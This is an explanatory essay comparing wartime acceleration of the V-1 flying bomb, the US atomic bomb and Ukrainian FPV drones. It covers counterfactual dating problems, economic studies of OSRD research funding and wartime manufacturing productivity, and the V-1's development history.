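# How wartime pressure accelerates military technology: the V-1, atomic weapons and recent drone development compared

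## What it means for a war to speed up a weapon

A war speeds up a weapon if the weapon comes into use sooner than it would have without the war. Commonly cited examples are jet aircraft, guided missiles and the atomic bomb in the Second World War and, since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, small attack drones. A weapon's appearance during a war doesn't prove that the war sped it up, because it might have appeared just as soon in peacetime.

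The counterfactual is what would have happened had there been no war. Historians can estimate it and can never observe it. Written as a subtraction, the claim looks like this:

acceleration = date of first use without the war − actual date of first use

To measure how much a war sped up a weapon, we compare the date the weapon appeared with the date it would have appeared without the war. Records give the first date, but the second is always an estimate, and the size of the acceleration depends on it. If the V-1 flying bomb, which Germany launched in 1944, would otherwise have appeared in 1946, the war saved two years. If no peacetime air force would ever have bought one, there is no second date and the acceleration cannot be calculated.

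Comparing years of war with years of peace is of limited help. According to IEEE-USA InSight, a publication for American engineers, there have been few long periods of peace, and even those were mostly short, so historians have to guess what wartime research money would have produced in civilian hands. Economists call that forgone alternative the opportunity cost, and *War and technological progress* (2015) objects that praise for wartime invention usually leaves it out. This objection concerns whether war is good for technology overall. War could still have produced a particular weapon sooner, even if technology as a whole lost by it.

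In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Wellerstein (2014) warns that nobody can change one variable in the past and know the outcome. He builds his own counterfactual by looking for a moment when the work had stalled and asking what got it moving. In early 1941 the American government's Uranium Committee thought atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely any time soon. A British committee, known as MAUD, concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans supposed, and sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to the United States to make sure they understood. Wellerstein thinks that without that push, the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945. This estimate has a real basis in what officials believed at the time, but it concerns the effect of the British report and only indirectly that of the war. It also gives no date for when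 a bomb would have been ready without the report.

### Five stages

"Sooner" is easier to examine if one splits a weapon's history into stages.

1. Scientific idea: someone finds the effect, or sketches the device, on which the weapon will depend.
2. Decision to build: a government or an army commits people and money to making it.
3. Development: engineers turn the design into something that works in combat.
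4. Mass production: factories make enough of them to matter.
5. Adaptation in use: the enemy finds an answer, and the users change the weapon in reply.

In practice these stages overlap, but the people who ran wartime research saw their job in much the same way. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) studies the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran most American civilian war research from 1941. It quotes James Conant, one of the OSRD's senior administrators, who saw the basic problem as connecting laboratory, pilot plant and factory with each other and with the battlefront. Faster laboratory work did little to speed up a weapon if the factory was not ready to produce it.

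War can speed up one stage of a weapon's development without affecting another. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that gives the bomb its energy, in Germany in December 1938, nine months before the war began, according to the National Park Service timeline. They were repeating experiments that Enrico Fermi had done around 1934, and Wellerstein thinks someone else would soon have discovered fission if they had not. He cites the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who believed after the war that the Americans would have done so within weeks. The war therefore contributed little to the discovery, but it did change the funding and urgency of the work that followed. According to the US Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, the American project had too little money and no deadlines before the country entered the war, but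 by the spring of 1942 it had plenty of money and too little time. Gross and Sampat regard this kind of urgency as what distinguishes a crisis from other research problems.

In Ukraine the largest changes came late in the sequence. Hobbyists had been flying suitable drones for years. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, counts seven Ukrainian companies making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and more than 500 companies making 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. This 900-fold increase in production involved no new scientific idea.

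### Three weapons

The V-1 was a German flying bomb, a pilotless aircraft that carried a warhead to its target, and the first such weapon used on a large scale. *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* (Werrell, 1985) describes it as small and cheap, with an average range of about 150 miles. Its pulsejet engine burned fuel in about fifty bursts a second, which made the buzzing that Londoners learned to listen for. A gyroscope and a magnetic compass held the course, and a small propeller measured the distance flown and then tipped the aircraft into a dive. The German air force had rejected an earlier version before the war. Germany built at least 29,000 V-1s, according to the RAF Museum's *Fieseler Fi 103 (V1)*, and about one in four of those launched reached London.

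The atomic bomb required a new industry because uranium and plutonium do not occur in nature in a form usable in a bomb. Several countries looked into building one during the war, but only the United States succeeded, through the Manhattan Project, an army-run programme that employed over 130,000 people and cost more than two billion dollars. American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later.

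A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small drone whose operator sees through its camera, usually by wearing goggles. Civilians raced them for sport. Ivan Kovaliov, who trains Ukrainian FPV pilots, recalls in Science at Risk's *The FPV war* that soldiers who had flown them as a hobby attached munitions to their own racing drones and flew them into the enemy. FPV drones cost a few hundred dollars each. Both armies also use much larger drones for long-range strikes, including the Iranian-designed Shahed that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, but the table covers the small FPV drone, the one that went from toy to standard weapon within the war.

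Development time here means the time from the decision to build a weapon to its first use in combat.

| Weapon | Underlying idea | Decision to build | First combat use | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-1 | 1934: proposal for a pulsejet flying bomb | June 1942 | 13 June 1944 | 24 months |
| Atomic bomb (US) | December 1938: discovery of fission | 19 January 1942 | 6 August 1945 | about 43 months |
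| FPV drone (Ukraine) | 2011: first amateur drone race | None on record | 10 June 2022 | Undefined; 3½ months after the full-scale invasion |

Nearly every date in the first two columns is open to dispute. According to Werrell, Paul Schmidt started work on the V-1's pulsejet in 1928, patented it in 1931 and proposed a flying bomb with G. Madelung in 1934, though the RAF Museum dates the proposal to 1935. Flying bombs in general date back at least to the First World War. The American inventors Peter Hewitt and Elmer Sperry were arranging demonstrations of one in November 1916, and a French pilotless aircraft flew for 51 minutes in September 1918.

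The decision is also hard to date. In June 1942 Erhard Milch, who ran production for the German air force, gave the flying bomb the highest priority. The RAF Museum calls this the first production order, while Werrell dates the decision for full production to 26 May 1943. June 1942 is the more useful date here because most of the development still lay ahead, and the first test flight came only that December.

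The start of the American bomb project is hard to date. "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project," according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*. On 9 October 1941 President Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the head of OSRD, to move as fast as possible but not beyond research and development. On 19 January 1942 he returned Bush's report with a handwritten "OK". He handed construction to the army in June and approved the full-scale plants on 28 December. The table uses January because the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* dates Roosevelt's approval of the bomb's production to that month. Using December would also be defensible and would shorten the development time to 31 months, while using October 1941 would lengthen it to 46.

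The FPV drone began as a hobby and became a weapon through improvisation rather than an official programme. IDSA's *First Person View FPV Drones*, from an Indian defence institute, places the first amateur drone race in Karlsruhe, Germany, in 2011. Euromaidan Press' *Fourth house. Blue doors* (2026) dates the first successful combat strike to 10 June 2022 and describes it as improvised, with no doctrine or procurement behind it. Kovaliov puts the first use in August or September of that year. The earlier date looks likelier, because by 11 August DroneXL's *Kamikaze FPV drone used for precision attack by Ukrainian soldiers* (2022) was already describing a video of two soldiers flying a self-built drone through the doorway of a house. It is harder to say whether the June strike was the world's first, since that claim comes from an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, in an article marking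 the anniversary.

### What the starting date does to the answer

The V-1 row is enough to show the problem:

1944 − 1934 = 10 years, but 1944 − 1942 = 2 years

How quickly a weapon seems to have been developed depends on the starting point. Measured from the decision to build, the V-1 took 24 months and the atomic bomb about 43. Measured from the underlying idea, the V-1 took ten years, five times as long, and the bomb took under seven, so the ranking reverses. The FPV drone, which has come to represent fast wartime development, took eleven years if one starts with the race in Karlsruhe.

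A long wait before the decision and fast development after it could mean that the war revived a neglected idea, or that the technology had only just become good enough. The dates alone cannot show which explanation is right. The Argus company had been working on pulsejets since 1938, and some of the V-1's ten years may have been ordinary engineering that no war could have skipped.

A short development time also does not show acceleration by itself, because simple weapons are quick to build in peacetime too. It has to be compared with a peacetime figure, and Kovaliov offers one for drones. He says new Ukrainian systems get into combat in seven months, while the timelines he has seen at NATO presentations run to five to seven years, roughly nine to twelve times as long. This is about as close to a counterfactual as the drone case comes, because it covers armies that are not fighting but are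 developing drones in the same years with similar components. There is reason to be cautious about the ratio, though. It is based on one instructor's account, and he also complains that Western manufacturers try to make a single drone do every job, so part of the gap comes from building a different product.

Development time ends once a weapon is in use. After that, the useful measure is the adaptation cycle, the time between one side's new device or tactic and the other side's working answer. Russia's use of jet-powered attack drones against Ukraine is a recent example. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, reports that nearly half of those launched at the start of the summer of 2026 escaped interception, and that by early December Ukraine's General Staff put its interception rate at 77.4 per cent. A few days later the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi,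 gave reporters a figure of 80 per cent, according to Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. The cycle therefore took about half a year, if intercepting four in five counts as a working answer. Drapatyi called the remaining fifth "a bloody awful situation". Analysts have to choose what marks the end of an adaptation cycle, just as they have to choose what marks the start of development time.

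Sometimes an upgrade only forces the enemy to use more equipment to stop the weapon. Ukraine jams Russia's Shahed drones by transmitting interference that prevents their receivers from recovering the signals they need. Russia has responded by fitting the drones with bigger antennas. Ukraine can still stop the upgraded drones, but it needs roughly twice as many jammers for each one, officials and experts told Livingstone (2026), in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming*.

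Estimates of the usual length of a cycle differ. Molloy, who interviewed 38 soldiers, manufacturers and specialists, writes of innovation cycles lasting weeks. Kovaliov says new tactics appear every two to three months and that something upsets the whole combat strategy every half year. Both can be right, since a change of radio frequency is smaller than a new class of drone. Neither figure measures acceleration, because in peacetime nobody is shooting the drones down, so there is no ordinary adaptation cycle to compare them with.

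### Four mechanisms, and a question about AI

A war might speed up a weapon in at least four ways. It can revive a shelved idea, because a design that an air force rejected as too inaccurate or too expensive may be worth reconsidering once the front line has moved or bombers are scarce. It can concentrate money on parallel development, which means funding several technical routes to one goal at once, knowing that some will fail. It can force each side to respond to the other, since an effective countermeasure (a device or tactic that reduces a weapon's effect) leaves the weapon's owner with little choice but to change the weapon. And it can bring battlefield experience back to the factory, so that manufacturers can use what pilots learn one month to change what they build the next.

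The first two of these are clearest in the V-1 and the atomic bomb, and the others are clearest in Ukraine. It is uncertain how far any of them applies to other technologies. Gross and Sampat think the OSRD has lessons for later crises, but they also caution against generalising from the Second World War.

People now most want to generalise from these cases to artificial intelligence. Some Ukrainian drones carry terminal guidance, software that steers the drone to a target chosen by a person over the last part of its flight, even after jamming has cut the radio link. In these drones, AI is part of a weapon and under direct pressure from an enemy. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, come mostly from companies with civilian customers. Ord (2022), writing on the atomic bomb as a precedent for new technologies, lists similar differences: there is no total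 war, the technologies are not weapons, and companies have taken the place of competing national programmes. The war in Ukraine may be speeding up AI as a whole, as earlier wars sped up weapons, or only the small part of AI that drones need to fly through jamming.

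## What economic studies find about war and innovation

Economists usually study wartime innovation by comparing many firms, places or years that a war affected to different degrees. Most of the work concerns the United States, whose government paid for research on an unprecedented scale in the Second World War and kept the records. This research money seems to have increased invention for decades in the places that received it, but American factories as a whole probably became less efficient during the war.

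### How the OSRD bought research

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush and a few other science administrators persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee that would apply civilian science to military problems. It had eight members, no other staff and no precedent. A year later Roosevelt enlarged it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which could also develop devices and pay for medical research, and which grew to about 1,500 people. Gross and Sampat reconstruct how the OSRD worked.

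Ideas came from the office's own scientists, the armed services and Allied governments. For weapons research, a specialist section turned an idea into a proposal with a plan, likely contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. He approved urgent requests on the spot. He later thought most of the worthwhile programmes had started in the sections, where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. The office mostly avoided basic science because Conant believed it should be done before a crisis. When nobody knew which approach would work, the office funded several rival ones.

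The OSRD contracted its research to universities and companies. It surveyed their laboratories and staff, and chose contractors for speed and quality rather than cost. Work often began on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. Contracts were short, such as six months, and stated the objective in general terms so researchers could choose their own methods.

A dispute over patents nearly ended the arrangement with industry. The first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention. Several companies refused to sign, because they were lending their best people at cost and the government could then license the results to a competitor. The revised contract gave the company the first right to patent and the government a free licence for military use. The OSRD kept the original, stricter terms for large university programmes such as radar, and moved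 its fission contracts to those terms once a bomb looked possible.

Each division had military liaison officers to connect laboratories with troops. These officers arranged field tests and helped move devices into manufacturing. A separate field service sent staff to study problems at the front and help soldiers use the new equipment. The liaison officers changed jobs so often that the office never fully solved the problem of working with the military.

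Spending rose from $6.2 million in 1940-41 to $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million in 1942-43, a 23-fold increase in two years. By mid-1946, total spending was over $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars.

Much of this organisation must have saved time, but Gross and Sampat cannot say how much, because no peacetime agency was doing the same work for comparison. They also warn that many accounts of the office come from people who ran it and had policies to promote.

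### Patents in the places it funded

For a statistical test, Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and matched the resulting inventions to American patents. Their unit is the technology cluster, meaning one field of technology in one county. For each cluster they calculate the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD money, which they call the OSRD rate. They then follow the cluster's patents from 1930 to 1970. Simplified, their equation is:

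log(patents) = cluster's usual level + national level that year + β × log(OSRD rate)

The first term removes permanent differences between clusters, such as a county's long-standing inventiveness. The second removes anything that affected the whole country in a given year. The coefficient β, estimated separately for each year, then measures how much patenting in heavily funded clusters had grown relative to the rest. If β is close to zero before the war, the two groups were following parallel trends, which makes it more plausible that the money caused any later gap.

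They find no significant difference in patent growth before 1940 between clusters that later received OSRD funding and those that did not. Patenting in the funded clusters jumped during the war, fell back when it ended, and then climbed for decades. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding, and one supporting estimate puts the gap at 60 per cent. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT's radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell almost to their old level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

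The reason the effect lasted is less obvious. Gross and Sampat's explanation is that companies and inventors gathered where others already were, and that the war had determined where this began. They also checked whether later inventors were simply building on OSRD patents, but almost all the growth came from patents that did not cite them. Continued government funding doesn't explain it either, because the gap was about as large in clusters that received little federal money after the war.

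There are two reasons to read the 40 to 50 per cent figure cautiously. First, lightly funded clusters declined after the war, which suggests that some invention moved between places. If so, the gap between places overstates the national gain. Second, the OSRD did not award contracts at random, and the whole effect comes from counties that were already in the top 5 per cent for patents in the 1930s. Parallel trends before 1940 make it less likely that these counties would have taken off anyway, but electronics was a young field and might have grown up around Boston without the war. In the fields the OSRD funded most, American patenting had grown over 50 per cent more than foreign patenting by 1970, which slightly strengthens the case that the funding caused the growth.

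### Factories that got worse at making things

Alexander Field, an economic historian, studied production rather than research and reached a much gloomier result. His measure is total factor productivity, the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital together. He calculates its growth as what is left of output growth after subtracting the growth of the inputs:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

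Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds that productivity in American manufacturing fell by 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945, a total loss of nearly a fifth. From 1941 to 1948 it fell by 1.4 per cent a year, so three years after the war it was still below its 1941 level.

Field blames the wartime fall in US productivity on sudden and temporary changes in what factories made, hoarding during shortages, and the loss of raw materials such as natural rubber. Retooling alone can sharply reduce output. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, repeats Field's peacetime example of Ford, whose output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927 while it changed from the Model T to the Model A. During the war, much of American industry was retooling at the same time.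 Workers improved with practice, and productivity rose between 1942 and 1943, according to a passage from Field in Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023). But the gain was smaller than the previous year's drop, and another round of product changes in 1944 set off a new decline.

Field (2025) admits in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that the figures for the war years are shaky. Adding up different products requires prices, and bombers were not sold on an open market. The B-29 cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, its higher price reflected quality and productivity held up. If it was worth two, a third of the apparent output was inflation. Wartime statisticians could not tell which was true and assumed that munitions prices were flat.

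Field therefore puts more weight on 1941 and 1948, when the economy was making ordinary goods. 1941 can be treated as a peacetime year because barely 5 per cent of American defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had happened by that December. Field assumes that without the war, manufacturing productivity would have kept growing at about 3 per cent a year, as it did from 1929 to 1941. The size of the total loss depends on that assumption, but the measured fall doesn't.

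The 2025 symposium on Field's book drew mostly friendly criticism. Peter Meyer raised the argument that the wartime workforce was less experienced, which could make factories look inefficient when only their staff had changed. Field replied that employers prized women for small-parts assembly, and that the switch to new products had made much of the old experience useless. Vincent Geloso offered supporting data from Canada. David Mitch thought the book was really about the difficulty of mobilising rather than what came after. Field disagreed, and added that his conclusion about the post-war economy would hold even if wartime productivity had risen, because most of what factories learned applied to goods they soon stopped making.

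Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's case and, according to Field (2017) in *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential*, holds that wartime mobilisation laid the foundations for growth after 1945. Rockoff accepts most of Field's case but suspects that the war left engineers and managers more willing to attempt difficult things. This could well be true, though Field grants that it is hard to know how to test it.

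These findings are consistent with those of Gross and Sampat, who count inventions, while Field measures how efficiently factories turned labour and machinery into goods. A country at war can invent faster while manufacturing less efficiently, and its government may accept the waste to get a weapon it badly wants.

### Aircraft plants under pressure

Wartime production looked most impressive in the aircraft industry. Earlier economists had noticed that aircraft plants needed fewer hours per aircraft as they built more of them, and credited "learning by doing". In *Learning by Necessity*, Ethan Ilzetzki (2023) argues that the cause may run the other way, because officials sent orders to the plants they expected to deliver, so plants that were already good got more practice. He shows that the plants with the most accumulated output had been more productive a year earlier.

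To get around this, he uses changes in orders that came from military strategy and had nothing to do with how well a particular plant was doing. The need for bombers, fighters or transport aircraft shifted with the fighting, so he predicts each plant's demand from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants in the country. A bomber plant then counts as facing high demand because the air force wanted bombers, regardless of the plant's own record.

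The data come from monthly reports by 61 plants making 83 models, including the hours of work that went into the last aircraft delivered each month. When demand for a plant's aircraft rose by 1 per cent, its productivity rose by about a third of 1 per cent within a year. The gains were largest in plants that were already using their buildings and machines hard. Output per hour grew 60 per cent more in these plants than in less stretched ones, and total factor productivity grew twice as much. Ilzetzki calls this learning by necessity. A plant without spare capacity cannot meet a new order by running another shift, so it has to find a better method.

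The methods are fairly well documented. Plants replaced near-handmade construction with production lines. They also sent work out to smaller feeder plants, and for the median plant the feeders' share of the hours rose from 10 to 30 per cent. Managers fought absenteeism with measures ranging from childcare to prize draws for perfect attendance.

Field finds that productivity fell in wartime manufacturing, while Ilzetzki finds that it rose in aircraft production, the largest wartime industry. Much of this conflict arises because they compare different things. Ilzetzki follows each model in each plant separately, which leaves out the productivity lost in switching from a B-24 to a B-29, and Field thinks most of the loss occurred in such switches. Hours per aircraft can fall throughout the production of both bombers even if the changeover between them cancels the gain. Ilzetzki's method also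 removes anything that hit all plants in the same month, such as a general shortage of materials. He can therefore show that plants with more orders improved faster than plants with fewer, but his estimate would miss a slump common to all of them.

Field and Ilzetzki disagree about what lasted. Field thinks the lessons did not outlast the products. Ilzetzki cites historians who say that manufacturers kept and refined the new production methods, and he finds that among heavily used plants, those that had built more aircraft took out more patents in the following decade. Neither has good postwar evidence on the aircraft plants themselves, because the detailed monthly reports ended with the war. The result about plants working at full capacity is probably more useful for understanding weapons. It suggests that pressure can speed up production of an existing design, and that changing the design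 loses some of the time gained.

### Spending without fighting

All of these studies look at one war, in which money, urgency and combat came at the same time. In *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025) try to separate the effect of money from the effects of urgency and combat. They assembled quarterly American data from 1890 to 2015, including a new series for government research and development (R&D). Their statistical model lets each quarter depend on the previous 60, so it can detect effects that take up to fifteen years to appear.

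They study the effects of unexpected news about military spending. In the first years after spending rises, productivity, private investment and patents all fall. Productivity then recovers, and after about eight years it begins a second, longer rise. A dollar of spending adds less than a dollar to output in the medium term, but between $1.70 and $2 by year fifteen. Of the types of government spending they examine, only R&D is still clearly higher after ten years, which suggests that it drives the later gains.

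To test whether war itself drives innovation, researchers isolated surprise changes in government R&D in both wartime and peacetime. These changes coincide with the Manhattan Project, the moon landing programme and Ronald Reagan's missile defence initiative of the 1980s, but the Korean War brought no large rise in R&D. The correlation between R&D surprises and military spending surprises is only 0.17, where 1 would mean that they always moved together. The R&D surprises raised productivity at least as much as military spending did, and for longer. London Business School's *Defence spending fuels innovation*, a summary of the research, concludes that wars are not "special" as a source of innovation.

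That conclusion is a little too firm. The data cover 125 years and the effects take fifteen, so there are only about eight separate periods to learn from. The long-run effect of military spending remains if any two of the First World War, the Second World War and the Korean War are left out, but disappears if all three are. The peacetime programmes also had military motives. Antolin-Diaz and Surico attribute many of the big changes in R&D to rivalry with Germany and later the Soviet Union. Their study therefore separates the effect of research spending from the effect of fighting, but only partly from the effect of fearing an enemy.

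Work on non-military research strengthens their case. ITIF's *Govt R&D Appropriations Account for About One Quarter of Business Sector TFP* (2023) describes a paper by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, who found that American government spending on non-defence R&D also raises productivity in the long run. They estimate a return of 140 to 210 per cent, against about 55 per cent for private R&D, according to Trade & Industry Development's *Government-Funded R&D Leads To Long-Term Economic Growth*.

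If spending is the cause, a government could get the same benefit in peacetime by funding the same research, and the war only made it willing to pay. That effect can still be large. Before 1940 the American government spent very little on outside research except in agriculture, and it is hard to imagine Congress multiplying a new agency's budget by 23 in two years without a war. What would have happened to a weapon without the war then becomes a political question about whether anyone would have funded it, and when.

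Research funding would not reproduce two of the mechanisms, an enemy's countermeasures and pilots' experience of combat. National productivity figures are too coarse to show the effect of either.

### Failed projects and missing research

Survivorship bias, the common mistake of judging a process only by its successes, makes wartime research look better than it was. Suppose a ministry starts ten weapons, of which two reach the front in two years and eight never work. A historian who studies only those two will conclude that wartime weapons take two years. Any comparison of the V-1, the atomic bomb and the FPV drone is selective in the same way, because all three reached combat.

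The OSRD had failures too. It had high hopes for synthetic penicillin, which did not succeed, though some of its long shots did. Gross and Sampat limit the bias toward successes by starting from every contract rather than from a list of successful projects, but they still measure results by patents, which failed projects seldom produce. Ilzetzki's study has a milder form of this bias because it excludes the few production lines that made fewer than 100 aircraft or ran for less than six months. This is reasonable for tracking progress over time, but short, abandoned runs are also where one would expect the waste that Field describes.

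The other error is to ignore the research that the war displaced. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, OSRD projects had already involved 78 per cent of the country's leading physicists and 52 per cent of its leading chemists. Most would otherwise have worked on something else, and nobody knows what they would have produced.

There is some evidence of this loss. Antolin-Diaz and Surico find that patents fall in the first years after a military build-up. Rockoff gives the example of his father, a rubber chemist who advised the War Production Board and filed 0.8 successful patents a year before the war, 0.5 during it and 1.8 afterwards. One chemist proves very little, and Rockoff attributes the later rise mainly to the growth of the company, but the wartime dip is what displacement would produce in one researcher's record.

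Secrecy also displaced research. From 1940 the US patent office could order inventors to keep their applications secret, and at the height of the war it did so for more than half of the applications in some sensitive fields and up to 90 per cent in a few. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, report that affected companies without government contracts moved away from those subjects, and that other inventors built less on the secret work. The orders did keep the technology out of public view, as intended, but they also slowed some inventors in fields where the government was paying others to work faster.

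### No date for a single weapon

Wartime acceleration is the difference between the date a technology arrived and the date it would have arrived without the war, and none of these economists estimates either date. Gross and Sampat measure patents per year, Ilzetzki measures hours per aircraft, and Field, like Antolin-Diaz and Surico, measures the productivity of whole sectors or the whole economy. A cluster that produced 40 per cent more patents in 1970 may have got radar five years early or no earlier than it would have otherwise. The largest effects on patents and productivity also appear a decade or more after the spending, too late to show acceleration during the war.

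A more fundamental problem is that these methods need many comparable cases. Gross and Sampat can compare funded clusters with unfunded ones because there were hundreds of counties. There was only one V-1 programme, and no equivalent from a Germany at peace to compare it with.

Gross and Sampat's work includes one estimate, in years, of how far the war advanced a technology. In 1946 MIT described its wartime radar project as five years of work that had advanced knowledge in the field by 25. Taken literally, this means the war brought radar forward by 20 years. But MIT ran the laboratory, and Gross and Sampat cite the figure only as a description of the project. A better estimate for a particular weapon requires studying that weapon's history, as Wellerstein does for the atomic bomb.

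## How the V-1 went from a rejected proposal to a weapon

The V-1 revived an idea for a jet-powered flying bomb that the Luftwaffe, the German air force, had considered and rejected years before the war.

The idea behind the V-1's engine, the pulsejet, was older still. A pulsejet works in bursts, each time taking in air, burning fuel in it and blowing the hot gas out of the back. EBSCO traces the concept to the late nineteenth century and dates a French patent on it to 1907. In 1919 René Lorin, a French artillery officer, described a cheap, expendable engine of this type and proposed bombarding distant targets with jet-propelled pilotless aircraft.

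The practical difficulty was stopping the burning gas from escaping through the front. Paul Schmidt, an independent inventor in Munich, solved this with shutters that opened to let air in and closed under the pressure of each burst. The German government gave him modest support from 1933 and a contract in 1935, and in 1939 he demonstrated a pilotless bomber with a pulsejet, according to *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*. The Luftwaffe wanted such a weapon but shelved this one because of its range, accuracy and cost. The Luftwaffe had asked for a range of 350 miles, which nobody could then achieve.

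The refusals continued after the war began. In October 1939 Argus, an aircraft-engine company in Berlin, proposed a radio-controlled aircraft that would drop a ton of bombs and fly home. The Luftwaffe rejected the proposal in 1940 and 1941. It was already paying for guided missiles to hit ships, but it had no interest in a missile that could only hit a large area. It still had bombers for that, and in the summer of 1940 Hitler expected them to defeat Britain.

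Work on the engine continued despite the refusal of 1939. In 1940 the Air Ministry brought Schmidt to Argus, which had been developing its own pulsejet, and on 30 April 1941 one of their engines helped to power a biplane trainer. Oppenheim's *Research and Development of Impulsive Ducts in Germany*, a postwar British investigation, dates the start of Argus's work to November 1939, after the war had begun and a year later than Werrell does. Either way, Germany had no engine fit for a flying bomb before 1941, so the refusal probably delayed the weapon less than it seems to have.

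### Why the Luftwaffe changed its mind

In February 1942 Robert Lusser, an engineer at the aircraft company Fieseler, visited Fritz Gosslau at Argus. Gosslau sketched a small aircraft with a pulsejet under each wing, and Lusser sketched one with a single engine above the tail. On 5 June they submitted a design based on Lusser's sketch. Erhard Milch, the head of Luftwaffe production, reviewed it on 10 June. After years of refusals, the project had approval by 19 June.

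In *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, Werrell gives four reasons for the change. The first is the capture of France, which put launch sites much closer to England. The weapon no longer had to meet the old range requirement or use the radio control that experts had thought necessary for a longer flight. Germany had held the French coast since the summer of 1940, however, so this explains why a short-range weapon had become useful but not why approval came in 1942.

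The second reason is that the war had depleted the Luftwaffe and scattered it across several fronts. It was running short of bombers and men to fly them, and a flying bomb needed no crew.

The third factor was British bombing. Raids on German cities became more effective from March 1942, and Hitler wanted to retaliate. The Luftwaffe had objected before the war that a flying bomb was inaccurate, but accuracy mattered much less for retaliation, when the target could be the whole of London.

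Werrell's last reason is rivalry with the army, which was developing a long-range rocket, later known as the V-2. Neufeld recounts in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943* that in the summer of 1941 the army was arguing that its rocket would relieve the bombers attacking England. In March 1942 the Luftwaffe asked for a theoretical study of the rocket's worth. Hitler refused, and that spring the Luftwaffe started its own long-range weapon. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, also stresses prestige. The Luftwaffe had lost the Battle of Britain in 1940 and did not want the army to get all the credit for saving Germany.

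Neufeld thinks historians exaggerate the rivalry between the two services. The services' engineers kept working together, and in September 1942 Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, approved a joint anti-aircraft missile. It is hard to say whether the raids or the rivalry mattered more, because both intensified in the same few months.

Better engineering had little to do with this change. The engine had improved, but the flying bomb never became accurate. Fieseler promised that nine in ten would fall within 10 kilometres of the target. In German tests between August and November 1944, only 31.4 per cent of 258 V-1s met a much looser standard of landing within 30 kilometres of the aiming point at a range of 225 kilometres, or within 15 at a range of 100. The Luftwaffe had rejected an inaccurate weapon in 1939 but was now using one because it had a different purpose in mind.

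### A machine for a single flight

Milch assigned the engine to Argus, the airframe to Fieseler and the guidance to Askania, a Berlin instrument company. The three companies designed a machine that needed to work only once, for about 25 minutes.

The pulsejet suited the V-1 well. It was far simpler and cheaper than the turbojet, which powered the first jet fighters. It also burned a lot of fuel, wore out quickly and shook the airframe, which would have been serious faults in a piloted aircraft. The V-1's body was welded sheet steel and its wings were plywood, according to Military History (2022), so it used little of the scarce materials that other aircraft needed.

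The V-1's launch equipment offset some of the saving. A pulsejet of this kind does not work below about 150 miles an hour, so the V-1 needed a catapult and a long ramp to get up to speed. The ramp could not be moved, and Allied bombers could find it.

The engine also went into production before anyone fully understood how it worked. Oppenheim found that its designers had relied mostly on trial and measurement, and that Germany later set up a committee of scientists to work out the theory. Engineers could save time by building an engine that ran for long enough and leaving the explanation until later.

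The autopilot worked without any signals from outside, using gyroscopes, a compass and a pressure gauge that measured height. The designers considered guiding the bomb by radio but rejected this because the Allies could jam the signal. The autopilot was also cheaper, but it could not correct the course if the wind blew the bomb sideways.

The V-1 had a distance counter instead of a navigator. Before launch, the crew set the number of propeller turns after which the controls would lock and send the aircraft into its dive. If the crew had misjudged the wind, the aircraft dived too early or too late.

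### Why December 1943 became June 1944

Progress was fast at first. In December 1942 a bomber released a V-1 in a gliding test, and on Christmas Eve another took off from the ground under its own power and flew 1,000 yards. In July 1943 one flew 152 miles and landed half a mile from its target. That flight was exceptional, because only 28 of 68 ground launches had succeeded by the end of the month.

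The Luftwaffe planned to open fire from 64 sites on 15 December 1943, as *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* reports. The first V-1s reached England on 13 June 1944, six months late. (*The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives the planned date as 15 January, which would make it five.)

The missile was also unreliable. To save time, engineers were testing the airframe, engine, autopilot and catapult all at once, so after a crash they often could not tell which had failed. The regiment that would fire the V-1s made its first training launch on 26 October 1943, seven weeks before it was due to attack London. In December British codebreakers read reports from the German radar stations tracking the tests. Fewer than one in six of the missiles would have landed in London, even before allowing for crashes at launch or British defences.

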